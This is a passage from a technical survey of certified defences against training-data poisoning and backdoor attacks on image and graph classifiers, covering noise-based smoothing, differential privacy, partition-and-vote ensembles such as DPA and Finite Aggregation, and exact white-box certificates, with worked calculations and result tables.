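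Rose and Oprea combine these approaches. Their method trains a classifier on a random subset of the training data, with noise added to the features and, if required, the labels. To defend against backdoor attacks, it also adds noise to the test input. The defender can choose Gaussian, Laplace or uniform noise for the features, and noise of a different kind and strength for the labels.

### One calculation for four limits

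Rose and Oprea set separate limits on the number of poisoned examples and on changes to features, labels and the test input. Earlier certificates required a new proof for each combination of limits and noise. Rose and Oprea avoid this by building on *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues, 2020), which allows any type of noise.

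An f-divergence compares two distributions by averaging a convex function of the ratio between their probabilities. KL divergence and total variation are both examples. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If an attack can change the distribution of noisy training sets by a total variation of at most τ, a prediction is safe when the winner leads by more than 2τ, as with δ in bagging.

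Calculating τ directly is impractical because there are $n^k$ possible subsets. Rose and Oprea group them by *s*, the number of poisoned examples they contain, and average over the groups. Suppose the attacker may move each poisoned example by a straight-line distance of at most ε, and the defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature. The bound is

$$\tau = \sum_{s=0}^{k} \Pr(s)\left[2\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{s}}{2\sigma}\right) - 1\right],$$

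where Pr(*s*) is the binomial probability of drawing *s* poisoned examples in *k* draws, each poisoned with probability *m*/*n*. To include a trigger that moves the test input by up to ε′, the defender adds noise to that input as well and replaces ε√*s* with $\sqrt{\varepsilon^2 s + \varepsilon'^2}$.

Suppose an attacker alters 300 of MNIST's 60,000 images, and the defender uses 100 draws and σ = 0.5. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so a distance of 1 is the same as turning one pixel from black to white, or changing all 784 pixels by about 0.036.

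| Limit on each image | Lead required |
|---|---|
| Distance of 1 | 57 points |
| Distance of 2 | 76 points |
| None | 79 points |

A tight limit on each image helps a lot, but the advantage nearly disappears at a distance of 2. Rose and Oprea found the same pattern in certified accuracy on MNIST. Instead of total variation, their experiments use hockey-stick divergences, a more precise family of measures. For a chosen factor β, a hockey-stick divergence is based on how far the probability of any event under one distribution can exceed β times its probability under the other. If the defender knew these values exactly for every β, no method that uses only the vote shares could certify more.

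The averaging step can make the bounds looser than that. Its result would be exact if each classifier knew which original examples its noisy subset came from. Pure bagging meets this condition when all the examples are distinct, because the subset itself shows which examples were drawn, so Rose and Oprea recover its certificate exactly. They also recover BagFlip's certificate, but show that its proof assumes the classifier has this knowledge too. Real classifiers do not have it and may be more robust than either method can prove.

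### What the combined method certified

Rose and Oprea report the first certificates for bagging with added noise against attackers limited by how far they can move each example's features. They measure that distance as the sum of the changes to all features, the straight-line distance, or the largest change to any single feature. Gaussian noise worked best on MNIST in most cases. Uniform noise was competitive only when the limit was on the sum of the changes and less than 1.2% of the data was poisoned. Under the same type of limit, Laplace noise did slightly better than Gaussian noise once 1.5% or more was poisoned.

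The new method's largest gains over RAB were against backdoor attacks. On MNIST-1-7, with each altered image and the trigger limited to a distance of 1, RAB's certificates were useless beyond 0.5% poison, while the new method still certified over 45% of test images at 2%. But the dataset has only two classes, so a classifier that always answers "1" is right about half the time, and no poison can change its answer. Rosenfeld and colleagues include this baseline in their plots. The result is strong evidence that drawing subsets improves on RAB, but a certified accuracy of 45% is too low to be useful in practice.

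In another experiment on MNIST-1-7, the attacker could change both features and labels. Adding heavy noise to both certified some predictions against poisoning of up to 3.5% of the training set, or about 455 of 13,007 examples. Pure bagging with the same 30 draws cannot certify any prediction beyond 2.3%.

Label noise that left 90% of labels unchanged improved on pure bagging only for the two-class datasets, not for the full MNIST and CIFAR-10. An image with some noisy pixels can still be identified from hundreds of others, but each example has only one label, so flipping it destroys everything the classifier could have learned from that example.

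Feature noise also lowers accuracy. In the MNIST comparison, pure bagging was always more accurate than the noisy methods when there was no attack. If the attacker can change features a lot, the noise needed to hide the changes makes the images unrecognisable, and the defender does better with pure bagging. Rose and Oprea say they do not yet understand how much to rely on drawing subsets and how much on adding noise.

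### Removing the noise before training

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising*, offer a way to reduce the harm that noise does to learning. The defender adds Gaussian noise to the training images to hide the attacker's small alterations. A diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from pictures, then restores clearer images for training.

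The smoothing argument still holds with the denoiser because it receives only the noisy images. Two sets of images that are hard to tell apart before denoising cannot become easier to tell apart afterwards. Hong and colleagues' certificate covers attackers who keep their total alterations within a given straight-line distance. They tested the defence against seven clean-label attacks. The defence uses an existing diffusion model, so the defender must trust that nobody has poisoned that model's training data. Denoising the images does not correct flipped labels, which are outside this threat model.

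### Guarantees from private training

Differentially private training gives a similar guarantee without adding noise to the data. Researchers developed it to stop a trained model from revealing whether a particular person's record was in the training set. In its simplest form, changing one training example can multiply or divide the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, where ε is a privacy parameter, not a distance. A common method, DP-SGD, limits the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the sum of the gradients.

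A limit on the influence of one example also limits the influence of several. After *m* changes, the probability of the winning class is at least $e^{-m\varepsilon}$ times its original value, and that of the runner-up is at most $e^{m\varepsilon}$ times its original value. If the original probabilities were $p_1$ and $p_2$, the prediction cannot change as long as

$$m < \frac{\ln(p_1/p_2)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

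With probabilities of 90% and 5%, this certifies 14 changes at ε = 0.1 but only one at ε = 1. Stronger privacy (smaller ε) therefore gives larger radii, but it requires more noise during training and usually lowers clean accuracy. The probabilities are over repeated training runs, so the defender again has to train many models to estimate them. A single privately trained model does not have this certificate, because its answer may be one of the unlikely ones.

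Rose and Oprea trace this approach to Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), who bounded accuracy over the whole test distribution. Liu and colleagues (2023) extended it to individual predictions. Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026) combine private training with noise on the test input, so their certificates cover combined attacks on the training set and the test input. They tested DP-SGD and a version of Deep Partition Aggregation on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

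Saxena and colleagues mainly consider attackers who add or remove whole examples, the standard assumption in privacy research, whereas Rose and Oprea's attacker can only replace them. Rose and Oprea's certificates also hold for any learner, while those of Saxena and colleagues hold only if the training algorithm is differentially private. The two methods still share much of their mathematics, because hockey-stick divergences also define the more general form of differential privacy, which allows the limit on each example's influence to fail by a small margin.

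## Certificates from partitioned training data and a vote (2020–2023)

Because bagging draws its subsets at random, its certificates hold only with high probability. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA), the defence by Levine and Feizi, gives each training example to exactly one base classifier instead, so its certificate comes from counting votes and holds with certainty. It has three steps:

1. Compute a hash of each training example, a number that depends only on that example, and use its remainder after division by *k* to put the example in one of *k* parts.
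2. Train one base classifier on each part.
3. Run all *k* classifiers on the test input, and return the class with the most votes. In a tie, return the class with the lower number.

For images, Levine and Feizi's hash is the sum of the pixel values. With *k* = 50, an image whose pixels add up to 104,327 goes into part 27, whatever else is in the training set. If the defender instead assigned examples to parts in rotation, one example inserted at the front would shift all the others into different parts and change every classifier.

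Training also has to produce the same classifier whenever a part contains the same examples. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each part before training and fix the random seed, the number that determines the training program's random choices.

### The proof and a worked case

Let $n_c$ be the number of votes for the winning class *c*, and $n_{c'}$ the number for some other class *c′*. Inserting or deleting one example changes the contents of one part, so after *r* changes at least *k* − *r* classifiers are exactly what they were before. In the worst case, *c* loses *r* votes and *c′* gains *r*. The winner therefore keeps its place as long as its lead is at least 2*r*, or 2*r* + 1 if *c′* has the lower number and would win a tie. The largest *r* that satisfies this for every rival is

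$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_c - \max_{c' \neq c}\big(n_{c'} + \mathbb{1}[c' < c]\big)}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where $\mathbb{1}[c' < c]$ is 1 if *c′* has the lower number and 0 if not.

Suppose *k* = 50, and on a test image class 3 gets 31 votes, class 1 gets 12, and the other classes get seven in total. Class 1 would win a tie, so the certified radius is (31 − 12 − 1)/2 = 9. Nine insertions or deletions can at most reduce class 3's lead to 22 to 21, but a tenth could put class 1 ahead by the same score. If class 1 had started with 13 votes, nine changes could have produced a tie at 22, which class 1 would win, so the radius would have been 8.

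The general theorem counts a replacement or a label flip as two changes, so a radius of 9 covers four of either. But the hash assigns each image to a part by the sum of its pixels, regardless of its label, so a flipped image stays in its part and only one classifier changes. The vote therefore withstands nine flips, as Levine and Feizi point out in an appendix. Likewise, their median radius of 509 on MNIST covers 509 flips, about twice the number that the general count gives.

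The proof assumes that an attacker controls a classifier's vote if any example in its part changes, even if the change would not have altered that vote. Certificates that account for how the base classifiers learn can therefore be tighter.

The certificate also covers backdoor attacks if the defender computes it for the input containing the trigger. It then guarantees that the ensemble gives the same answer for that input as it would have after training on clean data. If the trigger would make even a model trained on clean data misclassify the input, the attack is evasion, which the certificate does not cover.

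When classifiers train on fixed, separate parts of the data instead of random subsets, the winning class needs only a slightly larger lead. Levine and Feizi consider 200 flipped labels among 60,000, with 50 labels for each classifier. With random subsets, 15.4% of the classifiers would see at least one flipped label, compared with at most 16.7% with fixed parts. Fixed parts let the defender know the vote exactly, without having to subtract a margin for sampling error.

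### Dividing only the labels

Base classifiers in DPA are weak because each one sees so little data. If the attacker can only flip labels, though, the images are trustworthy and every classifier can learn from all of them. Levine and Feizi's semi-supervised version (SS-DPA) therefore divides up only the labels:

1. Sort all the training images by their pixel values and deal them out to the *k* parts in turn.
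2. Train a network on all the images, without labels, to produce useful features.
3. For each part, train a classifier on those features with that part's labels.
4. Take a vote, as before.

On CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, the shared features came from SimCLR, which Rosenfeld and colleagues had also used. On MNIST they came from RotNet, which learns features by predicting how far an image has been rotated. The defender trains the feature network only once, however many parts the training data is split into.

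A flip changes one label in one part. It does not affect the order of the images or the shared features, so the earlier proof applies with *r* as the number of flips, and a vote of 31 to 12 certifies the prediction against nine flips. The images can safely be sorted and assigned to parts in order because flips neither add nor remove images. This also makes the parts equal in size, which matters when they are small. With 3,000 parts on MNIST, the median certified robustness was 645 flips with sorting and 606 with the hash.

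This guarantee disappears if the attacker can add even one image. The new image could alter the shared features and shift later images into different parts, which would affect every classifier. A defender could instead take the features from a network trained on separate, trusted data and return to assigning images to parts by hash. The training set could then no longer influence the features, so the general certificate would hold, but it would not cover poison in the data used to train the feature network.

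Levine and Feizi tested the extreme case of partitioning on MNIST-1-7, dividing the training data into 13,007 parts with one label each. They first sorted the unlabelled images into two clusters. Each base classifier predicts the digit of its one labelled image if the test image is in the same cluster, and the other digit if not. Nearly 96% of these classifiers agree with one another, so every prediction withstands 5,952 flips, or 45.8% of the labels. Clean accuracy and certified accuracy at that budget are both 95.5%. This guarantee is possible because the two clusters already match the digits closely, as they would in few datasets, and the labels are needed only to identify which cluster is which digit. In the worst case, Bshouty and colleagues' bound rules out any useful guarantee at such a noise level.

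### Accuracy against the number of parts

A unanimous vote among *k* classifiers has a radius of about *k*/2. If the winning class leads by a share *g* of the votes, the radius is about *kg*/2. Splitting the data into more parts raises *k* but leaves each classifier with fewer examples, which usually lowers *g*, so the radius grows only if *g* falls more slowly than *k* rises. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results for the general version, with median radii counted in insertions and deletions.

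| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one base classifier | Clean accuracy of the vote | Median certified robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 76.97% | 95.85% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.54% | 93.36% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.39% | 70.16% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.17% | 55.65% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.20% | 44.52% | None |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.94% | 89.20% | 20 |
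| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.64% | 55.90% | 4 |

Going from 1,200 to 3,000 parts on MNIST multiplies *k* by 2.5 and cuts the lead on the median test image from about 75% of the votes to 34%, a factor of 2.2, so the radius rises a little. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 250 parts multiplies *k* by five but cuts the lead from 36% to 4%, a factor of nine, so the radius falls. A network trained on 20 handwritten digits is right half the time, but one trained on 200 photographs is right less often.

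The traffic signs come in 43 classes, so with 100 parts each classifier sees about nine images of each sign and may never see some signs in poor light. Evening out the images' brightness before training helped considerably with 100 parts, but with 50 parts it raised clean accuracy only from 89.20% to 91.84% and the median from 20 to 23.

Voting can make up for weak classifiers if they make different mistakes. On MNIST with 3,000 parts, classifiers that were right half the time produced a vote that was right 93% of the time. Levine and Feizi gave each part its own random seed to keep the mistakes different. Using one seed for all 3,000 parts in the semi-supervised version raised the average accuracy of the base classifiers from 57.65% to 59.33% but lowered the accuracy of the vote from 93.90% to 91.60%.

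The next table gives the results for the semi-supervised version, with medians in label flips.

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of one base classifier | Clean accuracy of the vote | Median certified robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 80.77% | 95.62% | 485 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 57.65% | 93.90% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 89.06% | 90.89% | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 86.25% | 90.33% | 124 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 75.83% | 89.02% | 392 |
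| Traffic signs | 50 | 96.35% | 97.09% | 25 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 94.96% | 96.76% | 50 |
| Traffic signs | 200 | 91.54% | 96.34% | 99 |
| Traffic signs | 400 | 83.60% | 95.80% | 176 |

With good shared features, a CIFAR-10 classifier needs only 50 labels to be right three quarters of the time. At 50 and 250 parts, nearly all the classifiers agree on the median image, so the radius is close to its maximum and grows almost in proportion to *k*. At 1,000 parts, the leading class is still ahead by about 78% of the votes. The 392 flips are 0.8% of the training labels, more than twice the 175 that Rosenfeld and colleagues certified with features from the same method.

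The median radii of 25 at 50 parts look one too high. If all 50 classifiers agree and 25 of them switch to another class, the vote is tied, and only the class with the lowest number is sure to win a tie. That class makes up a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images, so no more than a tenth of them could have a radius of 25. Levine and Feizi seem to have reported the first budget at which certified accuracy falls below 50%, rather than the last at which it is still at least 50%.

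The general version loses a lot of clean accuracy on photographs. On clean CIFAR-10, DPA with 50 parts was 22 points less accurate than Shen and Sanghavi's ordinary network of 2018, and it protects against roughly nine poisoned images in 50,000. Part of the loss comes from the base classifier, since Levine and Feizi used Network-in-Network, a design from 2013. A learner that needs fewer examples could raise both clean accuracy and the radius, so these figures reflect the learners of the time rather than a limit of the method.

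Newer image features, such as DINOv2's, might raise the semi-supervised scores. Dey and Islam reached high accuracy with them, but they used all the CIFAR-10 labels, so their result does not show how accurate a classifier given only 50 labels would be. Their result also has no certificate.

### Finite Aggregation

DPA's certificate assumes that every change hits a classifier that was voting for the winner. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, made this worst case harder to reach by giving each example to several classifiers:

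1. Use a hash to split the training set into *kd* small buckets.
2. Copy each bucket into *d* of *kd* subsets, so that every subset receives *d* buckets.
3. Train one classifier on each subset and take a vote.

With *k* = 50 and *d* = 32, there are 1,600 buckets of about 31 CIFAR-10 images each. Each subset combines 32 buckets, or about 1,000 images, as many as each part has in DPA with *k* = 50. One poisoned image reaches 32 of the 1,600 classifiers, or 2%, the same share as in DPA, where it reaches one of 50.

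The defender gains because the attacker can't choose those 32 classifiers one by one. If a classifier already votes for the rival, the attacker gets nothing from corrupting it. If it votes for a third class, the winner's lead can shrink by one vote, and if it votes for the winner, by two. So the harm that poison in bucket *j* can do to the lead of *c* over *c′* is at most

$$h_j = \sum_{i \in S(j)} \big(1 + \mathbb{1}[i \text{ votes } c] - \mathbb{1}[i \text{ votes } c']\big),$$

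where *S*(*j*) is the set of classifiers that receive the bucket. A prediction withstands *r* changes if, for every rival, the *r* largest values of $h_j$ add up to no more than the lead, less one vote if the rival wins ties.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with six DPA classifiers. Three vote "cat", and the other three vote "dog", "deer" and "bird". One change can turn a cat vote into a dog vote and produce a tie. In the overlapping case, twelve classifiers vote in the same proportions, with six for "cat", and each bucket is used to train two classifiers, at most one of which votes "cat". One change can then remove one cat vote and add two dog votes, but "cat" still wins by five to four.

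Clean accuracy hardly changed in their experiments, because each classifier still learned from the same amount of data. On CIFAR-10 with *k* = 50, clean accuracy was 70.15% for DPA and 70.44% with *d* = 32. Certified accuracy rose by at most 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on traffic signs. All three of these gains came with *d* = 32, which takes about 32 times as much training as DPA.

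Wang and colleagues also applied DPA's simpler certificate to the same overlapping ensembles, to separate the effect of the new proof from that of the extra classifiers. On CIFAR-10, with *k* = 50 and *d* = 32, their certificate gave a larger radius than DPA's on 37.9% of test images, by an average of only 1.18 changes. On MNIST, with *k* = 1,200 and *d* = 32, it gave a larger radius on 58% of test images, by an average of 17.9 changes.

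Wang and colleagues also measured how much a certificate understates accuracy by letting the attacker use the whole budget separately against each test image. For one insertion or deletion, DPA with 50 parts has a certified accuracy of 67.85% on CIFAR-10. If the attacker must use the same change against all the test images, at least 68.79% of them are still classified correctly. The difference of 0.94 points is small, but they calculated it only for a single change, because the number of combinations to check grows quickly with the budget.

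As *d* increases, the subsets approach a form of bagging in which each example joins each subset independently with probability 1/*k*. Wang and colleagues observe that the bagging certificates depend only on the lead in the vote, while theirs also depends on which classifiers share an example. They give this as one possible reason why DPA does better in practice. At ten changes on CIFAR-10, DPA certified over 46% of test images and random subsets less than 40%. The comparison favours DPA somewhat, because a replaced example counts as one change in the certificates for random subsets but as two in DPA's.

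### A second round of voting

Votes for minor classes don't contribute to DPA's certificate. In the example with 31 votes for class 3 and 12 for class 1, seven classifiers voted for other classes. But a neural network gives every class a score, so those seven also rank classes 3 and 1. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) uses these rankings by adding a second round of voting. The first round finds the two classes with the most votes, and in the second, every classifier votes for whichever of the two it scores higher.

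Suppose five of the seven prefer class 3. The second round then ends 36 to 14, and the attacker needs 11 changes to reverse it, where the single vote needed ten. The certificate also has to rule out two other routes:

- The attacker can knock class 3 out in the first round, but two classes then have to overtake it. If the third-placed class has four votes, this takes at least 16 changes.
- The attacker can replace class 1 in the second round with another class that does better against class 3. This can mean taking votes away from the runner-up.

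The radius is one less than the number of changes required by the route that needs the fewest. If class 3 beats every other class by at least as large a margin as it beats class 1, the radius is 10. The number of changes needed to eliminate class 3 in the first round takes some care to calculate, because each changed vote brings one challenger two votes closer to class 3 and the other challenger one vote closer. An algorithm has to find the best way to divide the changes between the two challengers.

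The second round needs no extra training. Compared with plain DPA, it raised certified accuracy by up to 4.73 points on MNIST, 4.17 on CIFAR-10 and 4.02 on traffic signs, mostly at larger poisoning budgets. It can lower accuracy slightly when there is little or no poison, because it also counts votes from classifiers that are poor at recognising the input. With the traffic-sign training data split into 100 parts, for example, certified accuracy at five changes fell from 46.16% to 46.09%.

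Rezaei and colleagues also tested a boosted form of DPA suggested by an anonymous reviewer. It trains *d* networks on each part with different random seeds and averages their scores to produce that part's vote. One change to the training data still affects only one part, so the same proof applies. The table compares certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with *k* = 50.

| Method | Networks | 5 changes | 10 changes | 15 changes | 20 changes |
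|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPA | 50 | 58.07% | 46.44% | 33.46% | 19.36% |
| DPA, run-off | 50 | 59.80% | 49.09% | 36.04% | 21.30% |
| Finite Aggregation | 1,600 | 61.31% | 50.31% | 36.03% | 19.93% |
| Finite Aggregation, run-off | 1,600 | 62.56% | 52.55% | 38.83% | 21.97% |
| Boosted DPA | 800 | 61.00% | 50.94% | 39.29% | 25.97% |
| Boosted DPA, run-off | 800 | 61.87% | 52.71% | 41.51% | 27.47% |
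| Boosted DPA | 1,600 | 65.77% | 60.89% | 55.53% | 46.95% |
| Boosted DPA, run-off | 1,600 | 65.99% | 61.51% | 56.13% | 47.61% |

The second row is the most useful for a defender with limited computing power. DPA with a run-off uses one thirty-second as many networks as Finite Aggregation, but matches it at 15 changes and does better at 20. With *k* = 250, training took about 3 hours on one graphics card, compared with 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation with *d* = 16.

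Rezaei and colleagues report an improvement of up to 27 points over Finite Aggregation, from 19.93% to 47.61% certified accuracy at 20 changes. The run-off contributed 0.66 points of this, and the boosted networks contributed the rest. The boosted result is odd. Averaging more networks normally brings smaller and smaller gains, but going from 16 to 32 networks per part raised certified accuracy at 20 changes by 21 points. The same step on traffic signs with 50 parts always added less than one point. Someone should repeat this experiment before a defender relies on the figure.

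### Training cost and data needs at a larger scale

MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the traffic-sign dataset are small. In *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Wang and Feizi (2023) tested DPA on the larger ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. They shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels.

They first addressed the computation needed to run many networks. A classifier trained on a sixteenth of the data may not need to be as large as one trained on all of it. Computation grows roughly with the square of a network's width (the number of units in each layer), so they divided the width by √*k*. In theory, *k* such networks together need as much computation per prediction as the original network, and training them takes less in total because each one trains on only 1/*k* of the data.

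| Parts | Clean accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of one base classifier | Total training time | Time to classify 50,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no defence) | 52.5% | 52.5% | 5.3 hours | 15 seconds |
| 3 | 35.9% | 32.9% | 3.7 hours | 29 seconds |
| 4 | 32.1% | 24.0% | 3.3 hours | 32 seconds |
| 7 | 26.0% | 18.6% | 3.0 hours | 47 seconds |
| 9 | 23.6% | 15.4% | 2.9 hours | 59 seconds |
| 16 | 18.3% | 10.9% | 2.9 hours | 119 seconds |

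Training took less compute than for a single network, but classification became up to eight times slower because some layers, such as the last one with its 1,000 outputs, shrink only in proportion to the network's width. The saving should be greater for tasks with fewer classes.

Accuracy is the larger problem. Splitting the data into 16 parts reduces clean accuracy by about two thirds, and 16 votes can certify at most eight changes among 1.28 million training images. Wang and Feizi find more promise in easier goals. With 16 parts, the correct class is among the ensemble's 100 guesses for 83.2% of images, compared with 97.0% for the single network. But allowing 100 guesses is a strange substitute for an easier task, and DPA's theorem certifies only one winning class.

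Wang and Feizi suggest choosing the number of parts by dividing the size of the training set by the number of examples a learner needs to reach an acceptable accuracy. If 5,000 images are enough and the defender has 100,000, the defender can use about 20 parts. A developer can find how many examples are enough by training single models on small samples, without building an ensemble. Data-efficient learners are valuable because they allow more parts, and a conjecture from 2022 implies that partitioning with the most data-efficient learner is close to the best possible defence.

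This rule uses the accuracy of one base classifier as a cautious estimate of the vote's accuracy. On ImageNet the two are fairly close, and voting adds 3 to 8 points. On MNIST the rule would be far too cautious, because it would reject the 3,000-part ensemble whose members are right half the time.

Wang and Feizi also replaced the plain sum of pixels with a randomly weighted sum, keeping only the remainder after division by a large prime. The certificate does not need this change, because it holds even if every poisoned example reaches the most damaging part. But the change makes it harder for an attacker who does not know the weights to steer an example into a chosen part, and it makes two different images extremely unlikely to share a hash.

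DPA can also weaken attacks larger than its certificate covers. Wang and Feizi put a black square on randomly chosen training images, relabelled them as one target class, and measured how often the square made the ensemble predict that class.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Attack success, one network | Attack success, 16 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 × 16 pixels | 32 | 70.3% | 22.5% |
| 16 × 16 pixels | 128 | 95.0% | 83.5% |
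| 16 × 16 pixels | 1,281 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
| 1 pixel | 1,281 | 67.4% | 0.4% |
| 1 pixel | 3,843 | 80.9% | 2.1% |

Partitioning keeps the share of poison in each part about the same but reduces the number of poisoned images. When 32 poisoned images are divided among 16 parts, each network sees about two, which it can memorise without learning to associate the square with the target class on other images. Wang and Feizi call this "poisoning overfitting". An attacker can overcome it with more poison or a more conspicuous trigger, as the third row shows.

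The experiment does not isolate this effect, because the networks in the ensemble were also narrower than the single network. Together they classified only 18% of ordinary images correctly, so they may have missed the one-pixel trigger partly because they learned less overall. Training a single narrow network on one part's worth of clean data plus all the poisoned images would help separate the two explanations.

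## Certificates computed from the learning algorithm itself (2020–2026)

A vote-based certificate counts how many base classifiers' votes an attacker must change, and assumes that a single label flip can change any of them. But a classifier trained on hundreds of labels may keep its answer after dozens of flips. Suppose five base classifiers vote 4 to 1. Changing two of the four majority votes changes the result, so the vote alone certifies only one flip. Now suppose the defender knows that changing those four votes takes 3, 4, 6 and 9 flips, each in that classifier's own part of the data. The smallest successful attack changes the first two votes with 3 + 4 = 7 flips, so the ensemble withstands six.

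*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles Against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) builds a certificate called EnsembleCert on this idea. It is a white-box certificate because it uses how the base classifiers learn, while the older vote-based proofs are black-box and use only the classifiers' outputs. Finding numbers like 3, 4, 6 and 9 is the hard part, because there are more than 10¹⁵ ways to choose six labels out of 1,000. A defender cannot retrain on every set of flips, and so has to work out the worst set from the learning algorithm.

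### Decision trees and nearest neighbours

Such a certificate is easy to compute for nearest neighbours. In the earlier example of 101 neighbours that all agree, the prediction withstands exactly 50 flips, although smoothing the labels certified only 15.

A decision tree sorts inputs by a series of yes/no questions, and training picks the questions that best separate the labels. Flipping a label can therefore change the tree's questions as well as its answers. Suppose the best first question misclassifies 20 training examples and the second-best misclassifies 26. Each flip narrows this difference by at most two, so the first question stays the same after two flips. With three or more flips, either question could come first, so a proof has to cover both possible trees. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2020) gave robustness proofs for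 this kind of learner.

### LabelCert: a wide network as a kernel machine

A neural network learns in thousands of small steps, which are much harder to follow. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, avoided following them by studying very wide networks. In the limit of infinite width, a network trained with the hinge loss behaves exactly like a support vector machine. Its kernel, the neural tangent kernel, is

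$$Q_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\langle \nabla_{\theta} f_{\theta}(x_i),\ \nabla_{\theta} f_{\theta}(x_j)\rangle\big],$$

where the average runs over the network's random starting parameters. Two inputs count as similar if the same small parameter changes move the network's output on both of them.

This brings back the two-level problem from the early attacks on SVMs. Where alfa changed the attacker's goal, Sabanayagam and colleagues' method, LabelCert, keeps it and replaces training with conditions on the weights $\alpha_i$ that hold exactly when training has finished:

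- An example with weight 0 has a margin of at least 1.
- An example with the maximum weight, *C*, has a margin of at most 1.
- An example with a weight in between has a margin of exactly 1.

Two yes-or-no variables per example encode these cases, and a third encodes its label. The problem still contains products of labels and weights, but a label can only be −1 or +1, so a few linear inequalities express each product exactly. This makes the problem a mixed-integer linear programme, in which everything is linear but some variables must be whole numbers. A solver searches for the labels that push the test input's score furthest towards the other class. The prediction is safe if the score cannot cross zero. Otherwise, the solution lists which label flips would change the prediction, so the certificate is exact.

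The time needed to compute the exact answer can grow exponentially with the number of yes-or-no variables. Mohgaonkar and colleagues put the practical limit at a few hundred training examples. The original experiments tested graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations, using both the nodes' features and their links. Most of the training sets were far below that limit, with ten labelled nodes per class.

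### The robustness plateau

Sabanayagam and colleagues certified predictions in two ways. The first lets the attacker choose different flips for each test node, as most pointwise certificates do. The second, a collective certificate, finds the single set of flips that changes the most predictions across the test set, which requires an additional binary variable for each test node.

Individual and collective certificates can give very different results. On a two-class version of the citation network Cora-ML with 20 training labels, a 20% budget lets an attacker flip four labels. At that budget, the individual certificates certified no predictions for any graph network, while the collective certificate guaranteed that more than 40% of predictions would not change for every graph network plotted. For DPA, Wang and colleagues had found a gap of less than one percentage point, though only for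 a single change.

The collective certificate also revealed a plateau at budgets from about 15% to 30%, which here means three to six flips. For two of the networks, the share of predictions that survived fell by 25.6 and 27.2 percentage points when the budget rose from one flip to two, but by only 0.8 points, or two of the 250 predictions tested over five runs, when it rose from four to five. The plateau appeared on most of the datasets, though less clearly on some, and a few architectures did not show it on artificial data.

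Sabanayagam and colleagues could not explain the plateau. It was more pronounced with denser graphs, but a network that ignored the links also showed a short one. One untested possibility is that a few flips are enough to make a model predict the same class everywhere, which changes about half the predictions if the classes are similar in size. To change the other half, the attacker would have to reverse the model's predictions, which takes many more flips. The plateau on Cora-ML is a little below 50%, which is consistent with this explanation, but with so few labels it may also be a peculiarity of tiny training sets.

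An exact certificate for one model can certify less than a loose certificate for another. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) describes a method that divides the labels among several classifiers and handles much larger graphs. On two-class Cora-ML with 10% of labels flipped, its certified accuracy was 36.2%, compared with 32.6% for LabelCert. With 5% flipped, LabelCert was ahead, with 68.7% compared with 66.5%, but the difference was far smaller than the variation between runs.

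### ScaLabelCert: fixing the weights in advance

LabelCert is slow because each flip can change the weights of all the training examples. Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that this stops happening when *C* is small enough. Their condition is

$$C\sum_{j=1}^{n}|Q_{ij}| \le 1 \quad \text{for every training example } i.$$

No weight exceeds *C*, so this sum is the largest margin that example *i* could have under any labelling. If it is at most 1, every example receives the maximum weight, whatever the labels are. The score of a test input *t* is then

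$$C\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\, Q_{ti},$$

and, as with the two-class least-squares model, the worst attack simply makes the most harmful flips first. Sorting the labels by their contribution to the score therefore replaces the integer programme, and the resulting method, ScaLabelCert, can certify a single model trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels.

The drawback is a much simpler learner. An SVM's predictions normally don't depend on training examples deep inside their own class, but this model's predictions use every training label, weighted by its similarity to the test input. Mohgaonkar and colleagues describe it as a weighted nearest-neighbour model.

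They also certify kernel regression, which corresponds to a wide network trained on squared error. The regression's weights depend on the kernel and a regularisation strength λ, but not on the labels, so *C* plays no part. But the defender needs the similarity between every pair of training examples to calculate these weights, which means 2.5 billion entries for CIFAR-10. The researchers therefore ran kernel regression without partitioning only on the smaller MNIST-1-7.

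### EnsembleCert: the price of each vote

For each base classifier and each class, EnsembleCert needs the fewest label flips that would make the classifier vote for that class. As in Finite Aggregation, each changed vote narrows the gap between the winner and a rival by one or two. Finding the combination of changed votes that closes the gap with the fewest flips is a version of the knapsack problem, and a standard algorithm solves it in time proportional to the square of the number of classifiers.

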